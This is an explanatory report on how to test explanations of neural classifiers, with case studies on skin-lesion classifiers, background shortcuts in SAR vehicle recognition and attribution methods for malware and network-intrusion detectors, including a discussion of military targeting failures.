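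The researchers traced the failure to the veil network. They had trained it to separate the quarter of the images with the highest veil scores from the quarter with the lowest. But the veil is so rare that only 41 of 33,126 images had a score of at least 0.5. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in the veil and by 1.22 in blood vessels, so the network could separate them more easily by the vessels. The audit found that it did, since the blood-vessel setting raised the network's score by 4.9 and the veil setting by only 1.2. However, the veil setting was one of the three poor ones, so the audit might have missed the veil even with a better control.

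The researchers then built controls in which only the intended sign could help a network tell the images apart. They paired each image that scored high on that sign with one that scored low on it but was similar in the other six, and trained networks to tell the high images from the low ones. The images in each pair differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the intended sign and by no more than 0.158 in any other. The researchers trained four such networks for each of the four signs with usable settings. The audit identified the right sign for all 16, and concept activation vectors did so for 11.

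Concept activation vectors performed poorly partly because of the layers the researchers applied them to. The method scores a concept by the share of images whose class score would rise if the concept were slightly more present. In the last layers of two of the network designs, the gradient of the class score is the same for every image, so the share is always 0 or 1. The method might do better in other layers or with other ways of calculating the vectors.

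The result of 16 out of 16 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the four networks for each sign learned from the same pairs and should count as one success. One concept model supplied the labels for both the image generator and the controls, so a mistake in that model could have made them agree. With labels from a second concept model, the audit identified the right sign for all 12 networks it could test, but there were too few pairs to test faded areas, and both concept models had learned from the same images. The researchers also designed the matched controls after seeing the first ones fail, although before they knew the new results.

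### What a null distribution adds

Known-answer controls show that a method can find a feature that a network uses, but not how often it reports a feature when there is none to find. To measure this, Rahman and colleagues trained 18 networks on shuffled melanoma labels, which prevented them from learning what melanoma looks like. The audit still produced a positive and statistically significant response in 13% of its tests on these networks. The rule for the matched controls would have accepted four of the 18 networks as pigmentation detectors.

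The significance test checked whether a network's score rose consistently across the generated images. With enough images, even a tiny rise is significant, and a network can respond slightly to a visible change without having learned anything about melanoma. The more useful comparison is with the responses of the 18 shuffled-label networks. These form a null distribution, the spread of results to expect when there is nothing to find. If a melanoma classifier's response is T and there are R null networks, the estimated probability of a response at least as large by chance is

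p = (1 + number of null responses ≥ T) / (R + 1)

With 18 null networks, p cannot be lower than 1/19, or about 0.053, however large the response. A response can reach significance at the usual 0.05 level only with at least 19 null networks.

The comparison must also account for differences in scale. The original shuffled-label network appeared to pass because its largest response was only 2.3% of the typical value for the melanoma classifiers, below the limit of 25%. But its scores hardly varied from image to image. When the researchers divided each network's responses by the spread of its scores on real images, the figure rose to 47%.

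On this adjusted scale, the six main melanoma classifiers had an average response to pigmentation of 1.01. The null networks averaged 0.23, and 95% of them were below 0.88. The melanoma classifiers therefore seem to have learned something about pigmentation, or about a feature that changes with it. The raw response was also positive in nine retrained classifiers and in six trained on a different dataset.

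### When methods disagree

Rahman and colleagues also tried a simpler method, a linear model that predicts a classifier's score on real images from the signs in them. Like the audit, it identified the right sign for all 16 matched controls. It also gave the most consistent results when they retrained the same kind of network. But the two methods gave very different results for the six melanoma classifiers. In the linear model, blood vessels ranked first and faded areas lowered the melanoma score. In the audit, the blood-vessel setting raised the log odds by only 0.29 on average, while the setting for faded areas raised them by 2.17.

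The researchers could not have predicted this from the matched controls. Signs tend to occur together in ordinary images, which makes it hard for a linear model to separate their effects, but matching had removed most of that overlap. The audit had a different weakness, because raising the blood-vessel setting also reduced other signs, which partly cancelled its effect. When the researchers corrected for this, all six classifiers did respond to blood vessels. The disagreement about faded areas remains unexplained.

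Explanations can also differ between two equally good networks. Arun and colleagues trained the same design twice to detect collapsed lungs, then compared the two networks' maps of the same X-rays. The average similarity (where 1 means identical) ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the mapping method. The maps may still be correct, because the two networks may have relied on different features. But a hospital should not assume that an explanation still holds after the network is updated.

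### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution that better software cannot remove. The limit applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate contributions from the features, each feature gets the attribution that its own contribution would get alone.

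Suppose an investigator wants to use such an attribution to choose between two hypotheses about how the output changes as feature j moves up to a distance δ from its current value. For example, the output might rise with the feature or stay the same. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take values beyond this range on both sides, and the baseline gives some probability to values outside the range.
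- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with a function made of two linear pieces outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, any rule that uses only the attributions satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity here are the lowest rates of correct decisions among all the models that fit each hypothesis. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on these attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

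The proof changes the model outside the range until the attribution reaches any desired value, while keeping the model's behaviour inside the range the same. For example, the corner mark described earlier, with brightness b = 2, added 4 × min(b, 1) to the log odds of pneumonia and got an attribution of 4 from integrated gradients with a black baseline. The attribution would also be 4 if the mark added 2b instead. But darkening the mark from 2 to 1.8 would leave the log odds unchanged in the first network and lower them by 0.4 in the second, so the attribution alone cannot show what effect darkening will have.

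The theorem concerns guarantees across a whole class of models, so some attributions may still be informative, and the networks that people train might be easier to explain. It does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete, or cases where the range includes every value in the baseline. In both networks in the example, turning the mark completely black lowers the log odds by 4, exactly as the attribution indicates.

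Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all of them. Plain gradients and LIME did no better on the three image datasets. The image experiments treated individual pixels as features, so attributions for larger regions might be more useful.

The researchers recommend changing the input many times and observing the output directly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a sensitivity above 90%, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. An engineer who already suspects a watermark in the corner can avoid most of these runs by changing the whole watermark at once.

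### Testing written reasons

Some medical models that work with both images and text can write a reason for an answer, such as a shadow at the base of the left lung. A fluent sentence may persuade a doctor more easily than a heatmap. But the written reason can fit the answer even if the shadow did not determine it.

Known-answer tests can also check whether the reasons a model gives mention what changed its answer. Suppose investigators add a corner mark to 200 X-rays of healthy lungs, and the model changes its answer to pneumonia on 100 of them (the numbers are invented). If only ten of the reasons for those 100 answers mention the mark, 90% omit something that changed the answer. The investigators should also read the reasons for the 100 X-rays on which the mark made no difference. If ten of those also mention the mark, a mention isn't evidence that it had an effect.

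If a model's explanation cites a shadow on an X-ray, testers can remove the shadow and run the model again. If the answer stays the same, the shadow was not necessary for it, although it may have contributed. Some medical models also change their answer when the user rephrases the question. If that happens with the same X-ray, an explanation that mentions only the X-ray is incomplete.

### Choosing a test

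| Test | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with experts' outlines | The map highlights the area a specialist would | Whether the network used that area |
| Random weights or shuffled labels | The explanation depends on what the network learned | Whether it identifies the right feature |
| Deletion, compared with random regions | The highlighted region affects the answer | Which property of the region matters, and how much of the effect comes from the gap |
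| Known-answer control | The method can find this kind of feature | Whether it finds weaker or unexpected features |
| Comparison with null networks | The response is larger than chance would usually produce | Whether the feature or something that changes with it is responsible |
| Changing a feature and reading the written reason | The reason mentions something that changed the answer | Whether it omits other causes |

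## Confirming a cause by experiment in radar vehicle recognition

For more than 20 years, researchers have suspected that networks trained to recognise military vehicles in radar images rely partly on the ground around the vehicles. The corner mark on the hip patient's film raised a similar suspicion, but several groups have tested the one about radar, and their results conflicted at first.

### Radar images and the MSTAR vehicles

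Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite, and a computer combines the echoes from many points along the flight path into one image. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) explains that each pixel encodes the energy and timing of the echoes. A metal vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where it blocked the beam. Radar engineers use the term "clutter" for the speckled ground around the vehicle and its shadow. SAR works at night and in bad weather, but the images are noisy and distorted. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues write in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that an untrained person cannot tell different vehicles apart in them.

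The standard dataset for radar vehicle recognition is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which US military researchers released in the late 1990s. It covers ten vehicles, including the T62 and T72 tanks, the BTR70 and BMP2 armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the usual test, a network is trained on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17° and classifies 3,203 images taken at 15°. Modern networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

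All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, but grass that is taller, denser or wetter reflects radar differently. If each type of vehicle stood on its own patch of grass, and the training and test images showed the same patches, a network could learn to identify the vehicles by the grass. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) traces this concern to work from 2004 and 2005, which found that several recognition methods scored well by using clutter (radar reflections from the background) that the training and test images shared.

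A much older story makes the same point about photographs. In it, a network trained to find tanks learned to recognise the weather, because the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one. *Machine learning and unintended consequences* quotes an email in which the computer scientist Ed Fredkin says the story comes from him. About half a century earlier, he writes, he attended a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks and suggested that the weather explained its success. *Detecting Tanks* mentions a 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall as a possible match for the research in the story. Fredkin's email describes only his suggestion and no experiment to test it, so the story is poor evidence that any network made this mistake.

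### Conflicting evidence about the ground

Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAHD*, built a network that classified 99.2% of MSTAR images correctly and highlighted the pixels that contributed most to each answer. When it classified a BTR70 as a BMP2, the highlighted pixels were scattered across the background. The researchers call the network's confidence in this answer high, but the probabilities they list are 46.41% for the BMP2 and 39.23% for the BTR70. The two class scores differed by ln(46.41/39.23), or about 0.17, so a small influence from almost any part of the image could have changed the answer.

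The paper concludes that correct answers rely mainly on the vehicle and its shadow, while errors often rely on the background. It shows only two errors in detail, which is too few to establish a pattern. It advises commanders not to depend solely on the classifier when it is wrong, but commanders do not know when it is wrong. The maps could warn them only if background highlights were much rarer on correct answers than on errors, and the paper does not give those rates.

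Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much the background contributed to classification in eight networks. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and background clutter, replaced each combination of regions with faint random noise, and calculated each region's Shapley value for the correct class's score. Clutter accounted for 27% of the total in AM-CNN, a small network designed for radar images, and 50% in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a larger one designed for photographs. Both classified about 97% to 98% of test images correctly, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference. In one of the other networks, the vehicle lowered the correct class's score for the four vehicle types that stood out least from the ground.

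Li and colleagues then intervened on a suspected cause, the signal-to-clutter ratio. This measures how much brighter the vehicle is than the ground, in decibels:

SCR = 20 × log₁₀(average vehicle brightness / average clutter brightness)

In MSTAR, each type of vehicle has a similar ratio in the training and test images, so a network can use the ratio to identify the type. The researchers removed this clue by scaling the clutter in each image so that the ratio took a random value between 11 and 14. Lowering a ratio from 17 to 12, for example, means multiplying the clutter by 10^(5/20), or 1.78. The clutter's share of the score fell, which is good evidence that the networks had used its brightness. Networks with many weights still used the clutter a good deal, and the researchers think these had also memorised its texture, which scaling doesn't change.

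Belloni and colleagues blacked out regions of the test images without retraining their network. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27% without the vehicle, and to 33% without the clutter. With the clutter blacked out, the network still recognised 99% of the ZSU anti-aircraft vehicles but only 5% of the BTR70s. When only the clutter was left, it identified 70% of the BTR70 images correctly.

Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022), of Germany's Fraunhofer institute for radar, reached the opposite conclusion in *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*. They concluded from the heatmaps of their own MSTAR network that it used only the vehicle and that "the clutter plays no role".

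### Why the studies could disagree

The networks may really have behaved differently. Among the eight that Li and colleagues tested, reliance on clutter varied by a factor of almost two. It also depended on how the images were prepared. One network relied less on clutter when the researchers converted the radar data with the official tool, which increases contrast.

The heatmaps may also have missed the background's effect, because they show diffuse features poorly. Clutter fills most of an MSTAR image, so its many faint contributions could add up to as much as the vehicle's even if only the vehicle looked bright on the map. Summing the attributions over each region would avoid this problem, which is one advantage of Li and colleagues' approach. The choice of method cannot be the whole explanation, though. Shaya cites an earlier study in which Grad-CAM, one of the three methods used at Fraunhofer,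 showed that a network with 97.6% accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles.

Testing a heatmap method on a network known to rely on this kind of background could show whether the method can detect that reliance. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes suitable images, in which researchers added noise to the clutter of MSTAR images according to the type of vehicle and left the vehicles unchanged. If a network was shown to rely on the noise but its heatmaps still highlighted only vehicles, similar heatmaps of an ordinary network would be little evidence of whether that network relies on the clutter.

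Blacking out regions can instead exaggerate the background's role. A vehicle on a black field is unlike anything in the training data, so the fall to 33% may be partly due to the unfamiliar image rather than the missing background. High scores can also mislead. Belloni and colleagues' network recognised 97% of the ZIL trucks from clutter alone, but they suggest that it may have answered "ZIL" whenever it was uncertain.

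### Training without the vehicle

Shaya's experiments from November 2026 masked the training images in the same way as the test images, so that the black regions would not be unfamiliar to the network. The background-only control used images with a black square over the vehicle, and the target-only control used images with everything outside a square around the vehicle blacked out. Shaya trained a ConvNeXt-Small network on each kind of image and averaged the results of three training runs.

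The experiments used MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, a much larger dataset that China's National University of Defense Technology built to replace MSTAR. *SAR-GTR* (2025) reports that a drone collected the ATRNet-STAR images. They show 40 models of civilian vehicle, from cars to trucks, in five scenes and from four depression angles. According to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the dataset was meant to provide more realistic conditions than MSTAR.

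| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle hidden | Surroundings hidden | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

With the vehicle hidden, the MSTAR network received only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge of the image, yet it still identified almost three quarters of the vehicles. Hiding the vehicle with a smaller square, which left more of the nearby ground visible, raised accuracy only to 74.9%. Belloni and colleagues had pointed out that radar waves can bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so the clutter contains real information about the vehicle. Such echoes should matter most close to the vehicle, but the network did nearly as well without that area, which makes them a less likely explanation for its accuracy. A small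 network that had not been pretrained on photographs also reached 61.8% with only the frame, so the effect does not depend on one design.

Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always at the centre of the image, so the black square that covers each vehicle also changes position. If buses tended to be on the left and cars on the right, a network could identify vehicles from the square's position without using the ground. As a control, Shaya therefore trained another network on black-and-white maps that showed only where the square was. It was right 5.2% of the time, which is about twice the chance rate but far below the 63.3% achieved from the background alone, so the square's position cannot explain most of that result. The square's size cannot explain it either, because it was the same in every image.

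The mask-position control does not rule out that part of a long vehicle or its shadow extended beyond the square. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because a visible piece of the vehicle should still help in new scenes. Background-only accuracy in those scenes fell to 6.9%, barely above the 5.2% from position alone.

The 63.3% may also depend on how the dataset's creators divided the images. They randomly assigned images from the familiar scenes to training or testing, and Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost identical. The network may therefore have recognised the exact spot where a vehicle was parked, which would not help it recognise vehicles elsewhere.

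### When the scene changes

The test on new scenes provides the strongest evidence that the background harms accuracy. The networks trained on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, then classified vehicles at a factory, in a city and in woodland. With whole images, accuracy fell from 96.8% on new images of the training scenes to 22.8% in the new scenes. When the surroundings were hidden in both training and testing, accuracy in the new scenes was 30.8%, with an improvement in all three. The creators of ATRNet-STAR had suspected that the background caused poor results in new scenes, and this comparison measures its effect directly.

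But the background explains only a small part of the fall. With the surroundings hidden, accuracy still dropped from 94.7% to 30.8%, or by 64 percentage points instead of 74. The ground could contribute more than this, because the target-only images still contained some of it. The square was 80 pixels wide, while the box around a typical vehicle measured 45 by 45 pixels, so about two thirds of the visible area lay outside the box. Cutting along the outline of each vehicle would give a cleaner test. Shaya reports an MSTAR study that did this, in which a network still recognised 97.2% of the vehicles.

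Training on many radar images did not appear to make a network pay more attention to vehicles. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. It learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden parts of them. After Shaya adapted it to the two datasets, it matched ConvNeXt-Small on whole images but did better with the vehicle hidden, scoring 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. Filling in missing ground may have taught it a lot about terrain, though Shaya did not test this explanation.

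Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background. The result shows only that it can extract more information from the background when nothing else is available. In new scenes, hiding the surroundings raised its accuracy from 16.8% to 26.1%, a gain of 9.3 points, compared with 8.0 for ConvNeXt-Small. That fits Shaya's conclusion, but the difference is small and was measured with only one way of adapting each model.

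These results also come from public benchmarks and use only the brightness of each pixel. Military systems may use other information in the radar signal, and Shaya notes that they usually have the viewing angle and compare an image with a library of reference images. A fielded system could rely on the ground either less or more than these networks do. Finding out would require running the same controls on that system's data.

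### From a usable shortcut to one error

A control network trained only on backgrounds can show that a shortcut is available, because it has nothing else to learn from, but a network trained on whole images may not use that shortcut. Similarly, a network learned to recognise hospitals from X-rays, but this did not show that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue.

Changing the ground under a vehicle and rerunning the original network comes closer to confirming a cause. Shaya cites a study by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50% and 60% when they swapped the clutter in the test images. Even this result does not explain any particular error, because a network that often uses the ground can still confuse two vehicles that look alike.

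For the BTR70 that Wijeratne and colleagues' network took for a BMP2, an investigator could run the following experiment:

1. Cut out the vehicle with its shadow and paste it onto the ground from 100 other images. Each time, record the BMP2 score minus the BTR70 score, which was about 0.17 in the original.
2. Cut the vehicle out and paste it back onto its own ground. Any change in the scores now comes from the pasting.
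3. Paste other BTR70s, which the network classified correctly, onto the ground from the misclassified image, and onto other ground for comparison.

If the first step usually made the difference negative, the second left it near 0.17, and the ground from the misclassified image made the network classify many of the other BTR70s as BMP2s, there would be good evidence that the ground caused this error. If the difference stayed near 0.17 on every kind of ground, the investigator should look at the vehicle instead, even if the map had highlighted many background pixels. The second step matters especially here because the two scores were so close that a faint edge left by the pasting could change the predicted class.

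### Failures outside the benchmarks

The best-known military account of a recognition failure involves a change of view. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a 2021 talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, about a test of an experimental program. The program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile, seen at an angle. When it was then given data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time. Simpson said the program was 90% confident in its answers, and he blamed the training data.

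The account does not give the number of images or the type of sensor. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so any of them could have caused the failure. Later retellings have also strengthened the claim. An article that Air Force Times carried in 2026 describes the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", although Simpson was talking about a test.

Shaya's other experiments show that a change of depression angle alone can greatly reduce accuracy. Networks were trained on 230 images of each of the 40 vehicles in ATRNet-STAR, taken at some depression angles, and tested on images taken at others. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

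Adding training images at a new angle for only some vehicles made the network worse at recognising the others at that angle. In one experiment, every vehicle had training images at 15°, but only 30 of the 40 also had images at 60°. At 60°, the network recognised 9.0% of the images of the other ten, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had training images at that angle. It assigned 89.5% of these images to one of the 30 vehicles it had seen at 60°, compared with the 75% expected if its guesses were spread evenly across all 40. Shaya attributes this to the network using the look of the angle as a clue to the class. Since the angle is known when the radar takes an image, Shaya suggests sending the image to an analyst if the closest reference images come from a very different angle.

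The prominent military AI failures of 2025 and 2026 were not cases of a model misrecognising a target. For example, Breaking Defense (2025) describes subtle model errors in a US Air Force experiment, where AI tools for planning attacks made mistakes such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather.

In the deadliest case, the public evidence points to outdated records and human decisions. On 28 February 2026, two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, whose sources said that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, then recommended it as a target, and some staff trusted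 the recommendations too much.

Other accounts describe failures in the records and their review. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to question the target unless they compared old and new images. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asks why the school stayed on the target list for years after US intelligence warned that it should be removed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the replacement for the military's ageing target database is years behind schedule.

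None of these accounts describes a network misreading an image of the school. On this evidence, the error resembles a wrong label more than a misclassification, and a heatmap or a background control would not have exposed it. Checking the record against recent images might have. As of 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its own investigation, and the software's role remained unresolved.

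## Explaining errors of malware and intrusion detectors

Someone who suspects that a network that classifies radar images relies on the ground can see where the ground is in each image. Security detectors classify inputs that nobody can understand at a glance, such as program instructions, the structure of a PDF file or network traffic statistics. An attribution method can still score each part of the input, but it produces a ranked list of items such as "asks for permission to send text messages" or "byte 49", and the analyst has to know what each item means.

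Experiments are also harder with programs than with X-rays, because deleting a few instructions may stop a program from running, whereas an X-ray with a masked corner is still an X-ray. The data keep changing too, as companies release new software and attackers rewrite theirs. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public detection tools and modify the code until no tool detects it.

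### Six criteria for an explanation

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six attribution methods on four neural networks from published research. Two of the networks detect malicious Android apps, one detects malicious PDF files, and one looks for vulnerabilities in source code. The researchers proposed six criteria:

- Accuracy: removing the highest-ranked features should quickly lower the score of the class that the network chose.
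- Sparsity: only a few features should stand out, because an analyst cannot check thousands.
- Completeness: the method should produce a usable explanation for every input.
- Stability: repeated runs on the same input should give the same top features.
- Efficiency: the explanation should arrive without delaying the analyst's work.
- Robustness: an attacker should not be able to separate the explanation from the answer.

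Accuracy here is a deletion test of faithfulness. For an input x and the chosen class c, the researchers calculated

DA_k(x) = f_c(x with its k most relevant features set to 0)

and averaged this over increasing values of k. A low average means that the method had found features that mattered to the network.

Five of the six methods also work on images: plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP is the backward pass that HUDD uses to make its heatmaps. The sixth method, LEMNA, was designed for security. Like LIME, it alters the input many times, but it fits a mixture of linear models instead of a single one. The table gives averages over the four networks.

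| Method | Score left after deletion (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap of top features between runs | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| Plain gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

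Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP, or LIME for analysts who have no access to the network's weights. LIME, LEMNA and SHAP rely on random changes to the input, and this approach worked worst on the Android detector that reads raw instructions. Some apps contained more than 500,000 instructions, while LIME and LEMNA each tried only 500 altered copies. On average, two runs of LIME on the same app shared two of their top 50 instructions. All six methods did badly on robustness, since attackers can manipulate explanations as well as predictions.

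The better explanations sometimes matched what malware analysts already knew. For GoldDream, a family of Android malware, LRP and integrated gradients highlighted instructions in the function that intercepts text messages and calls. Other explanations exposed weaknesses in the data. One Android detector classified an app as harmless partly because it used a touchscreen, appeared in the phone's launcher and asked for internet access, although malicious apps often do these things too.

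Buyers of a detector rarely get its weights. Warnecke and colleagues suggest training a second network on the detector's outputs and explaining that network instead. In their tests, explanations of the copies shared about 70% of their top ten features with explanations of the originals for Android apps, and about 55% for PDF files.

### Copying a detector into a decision tree

A copy is more useful if people can read it directly. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, present Trustee, a tool that copies a model into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. With the settings that they suggest as a starting point, it works as follows:

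1. Have the model classify its own training data, and use its answers as the labels.
2. Draw a random 30% of these cases, train a tree on one part of them and test it on the rest.
3. Add the cases on which the tree and the model disagree to the data again, with the model's answers, so that they count for more in later rounds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 50 trees, and keep the one that agrees best with the model.
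5. Cut this tree down to the ten branches that classify the most cases.
6. Repeat the whole procedure ten times, and output the tree that agrees most often with the others.

Trustee measures agreement, which Jacobs and colleagues call fidelity, as the F1 score of the tree's predictions, with the model's predictions treated as the correct labels. High fidelity doesn't guarantee that the tree reproduces the model's errors. If a model misclassifies 1% of cases, the tree can match it on the other 99% and on none of the errors. Step 5 also removes the branches with the fewest cases, where rare errors are likely to be. Jacobs and colleagues justify this step by arguing that small branches often reflect quirks of the training data.

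Trustee was tested on a convolutional network that uses the first 784 bytes of each session to identify traffic from a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection. Trustee produced a decision tree that looked at only three bytes and reproduced every one of the network's answers on the test data. Three bytes were enough because of a fault in the recordings. About 90% of the VPN sessions lacked a header that all the other sessions had, which shifted the bytes after it, so the same position held different information in the two classes.

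The researchers then changed those three bytes in the VPN sessions to resemble other traffic. The tree would have misclassified all of these sessions, but the network's F1 score stayed at 0.955. It fell to 0.398 only when they altered the first 128 bytes. The network could evidently detect the same fault in the data from many other bytes. In slides from 2023, Jacobs and colleagues point to byte 23, which has the value 1 in sessions with the header and 101 in sessions without it. The tree had correctly revealed that the data contained a shortcut, but even its perfect agreement with the network did not show which bytes the network used.

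Something similar happened with a random forest (a large set of decision trees, not a neural network) that classified attacks in CIC-IDS-2017, a popular public dataset. It had a perfect F1 score for Heartbleed, an attack that makes a vulnerable server leak data from its memory, but the test data held as few as three examples. Trustee's tree recognised the attack by the size of the server's largest response. The researchers also noticed that the attacker's connections in the dataset never closed between messages, and they generated 1,000 new attacks with responses of similar size but shorter connections. The forest missed all of them. The tree's rule would have caught them, so the forest must also have relied on something else, probably timing.

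For another model trained on this dataset, the tree split mainly on the time-to-live field. This field starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and falls by one at each router. In the recordings, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the field's value revealed which traffic was malicious. The model's F1 score was 0.999 on the original data and averaged 0.282 on traffic from a university campus, where it recognised none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows. The campus traffic differed in many other ways, so the model's reliance on this field may explain only part of the drop.

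*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes an attempt to remove such shortcuts by collecting better data. Trustee first showed that all four models relied on the time-to-live field. After the researchers collected new data and retrained the models, Trustee's trees pointed to another connection setting, the initial window size. After another round, Trustee, LIME and SHAP showed no obvious shortcut, though subtler ones may remain.

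### Faults in security datasets

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias, where the data do not represent what the detector will encounter, affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, where a model is trained with information that would not be available in practice, affected 73%. This can happen when old and new malware are mixed in the training and test data. Many papers included no attempt to explain their models' decisions, so it was often unclear whether a model relied on a shortcut.

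Sampling bias can give an Android malware detector a shortcut. AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps, draws on Google Play, several Chinese app stores and other sources. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus products come from Chinese stores. A researcher who ignores this difference will train a detector on harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese stores, and the detector can learn to tell the stores apart instead of recognising malware.

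Arp and colleagues measured the effect by combining 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play first with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, and then with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. A linear model using the features of Drebin, a well-known detector, found 96.4% of the malware in the first dataset and 84.6% in the second, so it missed more than four times as many malicious apps. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so accuracy alone would have concealed the problem. The address play.google.com was among the five features that contributed most to a "harmless" classification.

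The model had therefore learned, in part, to recognise where an app came from. The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall this explains, because malware that gets into Google Play may also be harder to recognise.

When a neural network is complex, it can also be harder to notice that a test was too easy. Kitsune, an intrusion detector made of several networks, learns only from normal traffic and gives a high anomaly score to traffic that differs from it. Its developers tested it on a two-hour recording of a small network. Kitsune trained on the first 50 minutes, which were harmless, and later had to detect Mirai, malware that takes over household devices. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rule detected 99.6% of the attack traffic and Kitsune detected 88.2%. Trustee's decision tree for Kitsune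 also relied on the number of packets. Jacobs and colleagues confirmed the tree's explanation by reducing the volume of the attack traffic, which lowered Kitsune's anomaly score into the range of harmless traffic.

### Samples unlike the training data

Even a detector without such faults will get worse as software changes. Security researchers call this form of distribution shift "concept drift". Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) built *CADE*, which detects samples unlike the training data and lists the features that make them different. They mainly tested it on classifiers that assign malware to a family, a group of programs with a common origin. Such a classifier misclassifies any program from a new family, because it can only choose among the families in its training data.

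CADE trains a separate network to compress each sample x into a few numbers and reconstruct it as x̂. For each pair of training samples, d is the distance between their compressed versions, and y is 0 if they belong to the same family and 1 if they do not. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ[(1 − y)d² + y × max(0, m − d)²]

The term with d² pulls samples of the same family together, and the last term pushes different families apart until they are at least a distance m apart. The number λ sets the balance between reconstruction and separation.

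For a new sample, CADE measures the distance to the centre of each family and compares it with the normal distances for that family. If members of a family typically lie 1.0 from the centre and deviate from this by 0.2, a new sample at a distance of 3.0 gets a score of (3.0 − 1.0)/0.2 = 10. CADE flags a sample if its score exceeds 3.5 for every family.

To explain why it flagged a new sample, CADE takes the training sample nearest to the centre of the closest family. It then searches for a small set of that sample's features that, when copied into the new sample, bring it as close to the centre as possible. Ordinary counterfactual methods look for a change that alters the model's decision, but Yang and colleagues found that drifting samples were often so far from any known family that these methods got no useful signal.

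On Android malware, CADE selected about 45 of 1,340 features on average, and replacing them reduced the distance to the nearest family by 98.8%. A method that tried to change the detector's decision reduced it by 26%, but the comparison favours CADE because CADE selects features to reduce this distance. On network attacks, replacing the selected features reduced the distance by 79.9%, but only 1.4% of the altered samples would have passed as members of the known class, so the explanations left out much of what made the attacks unusual.

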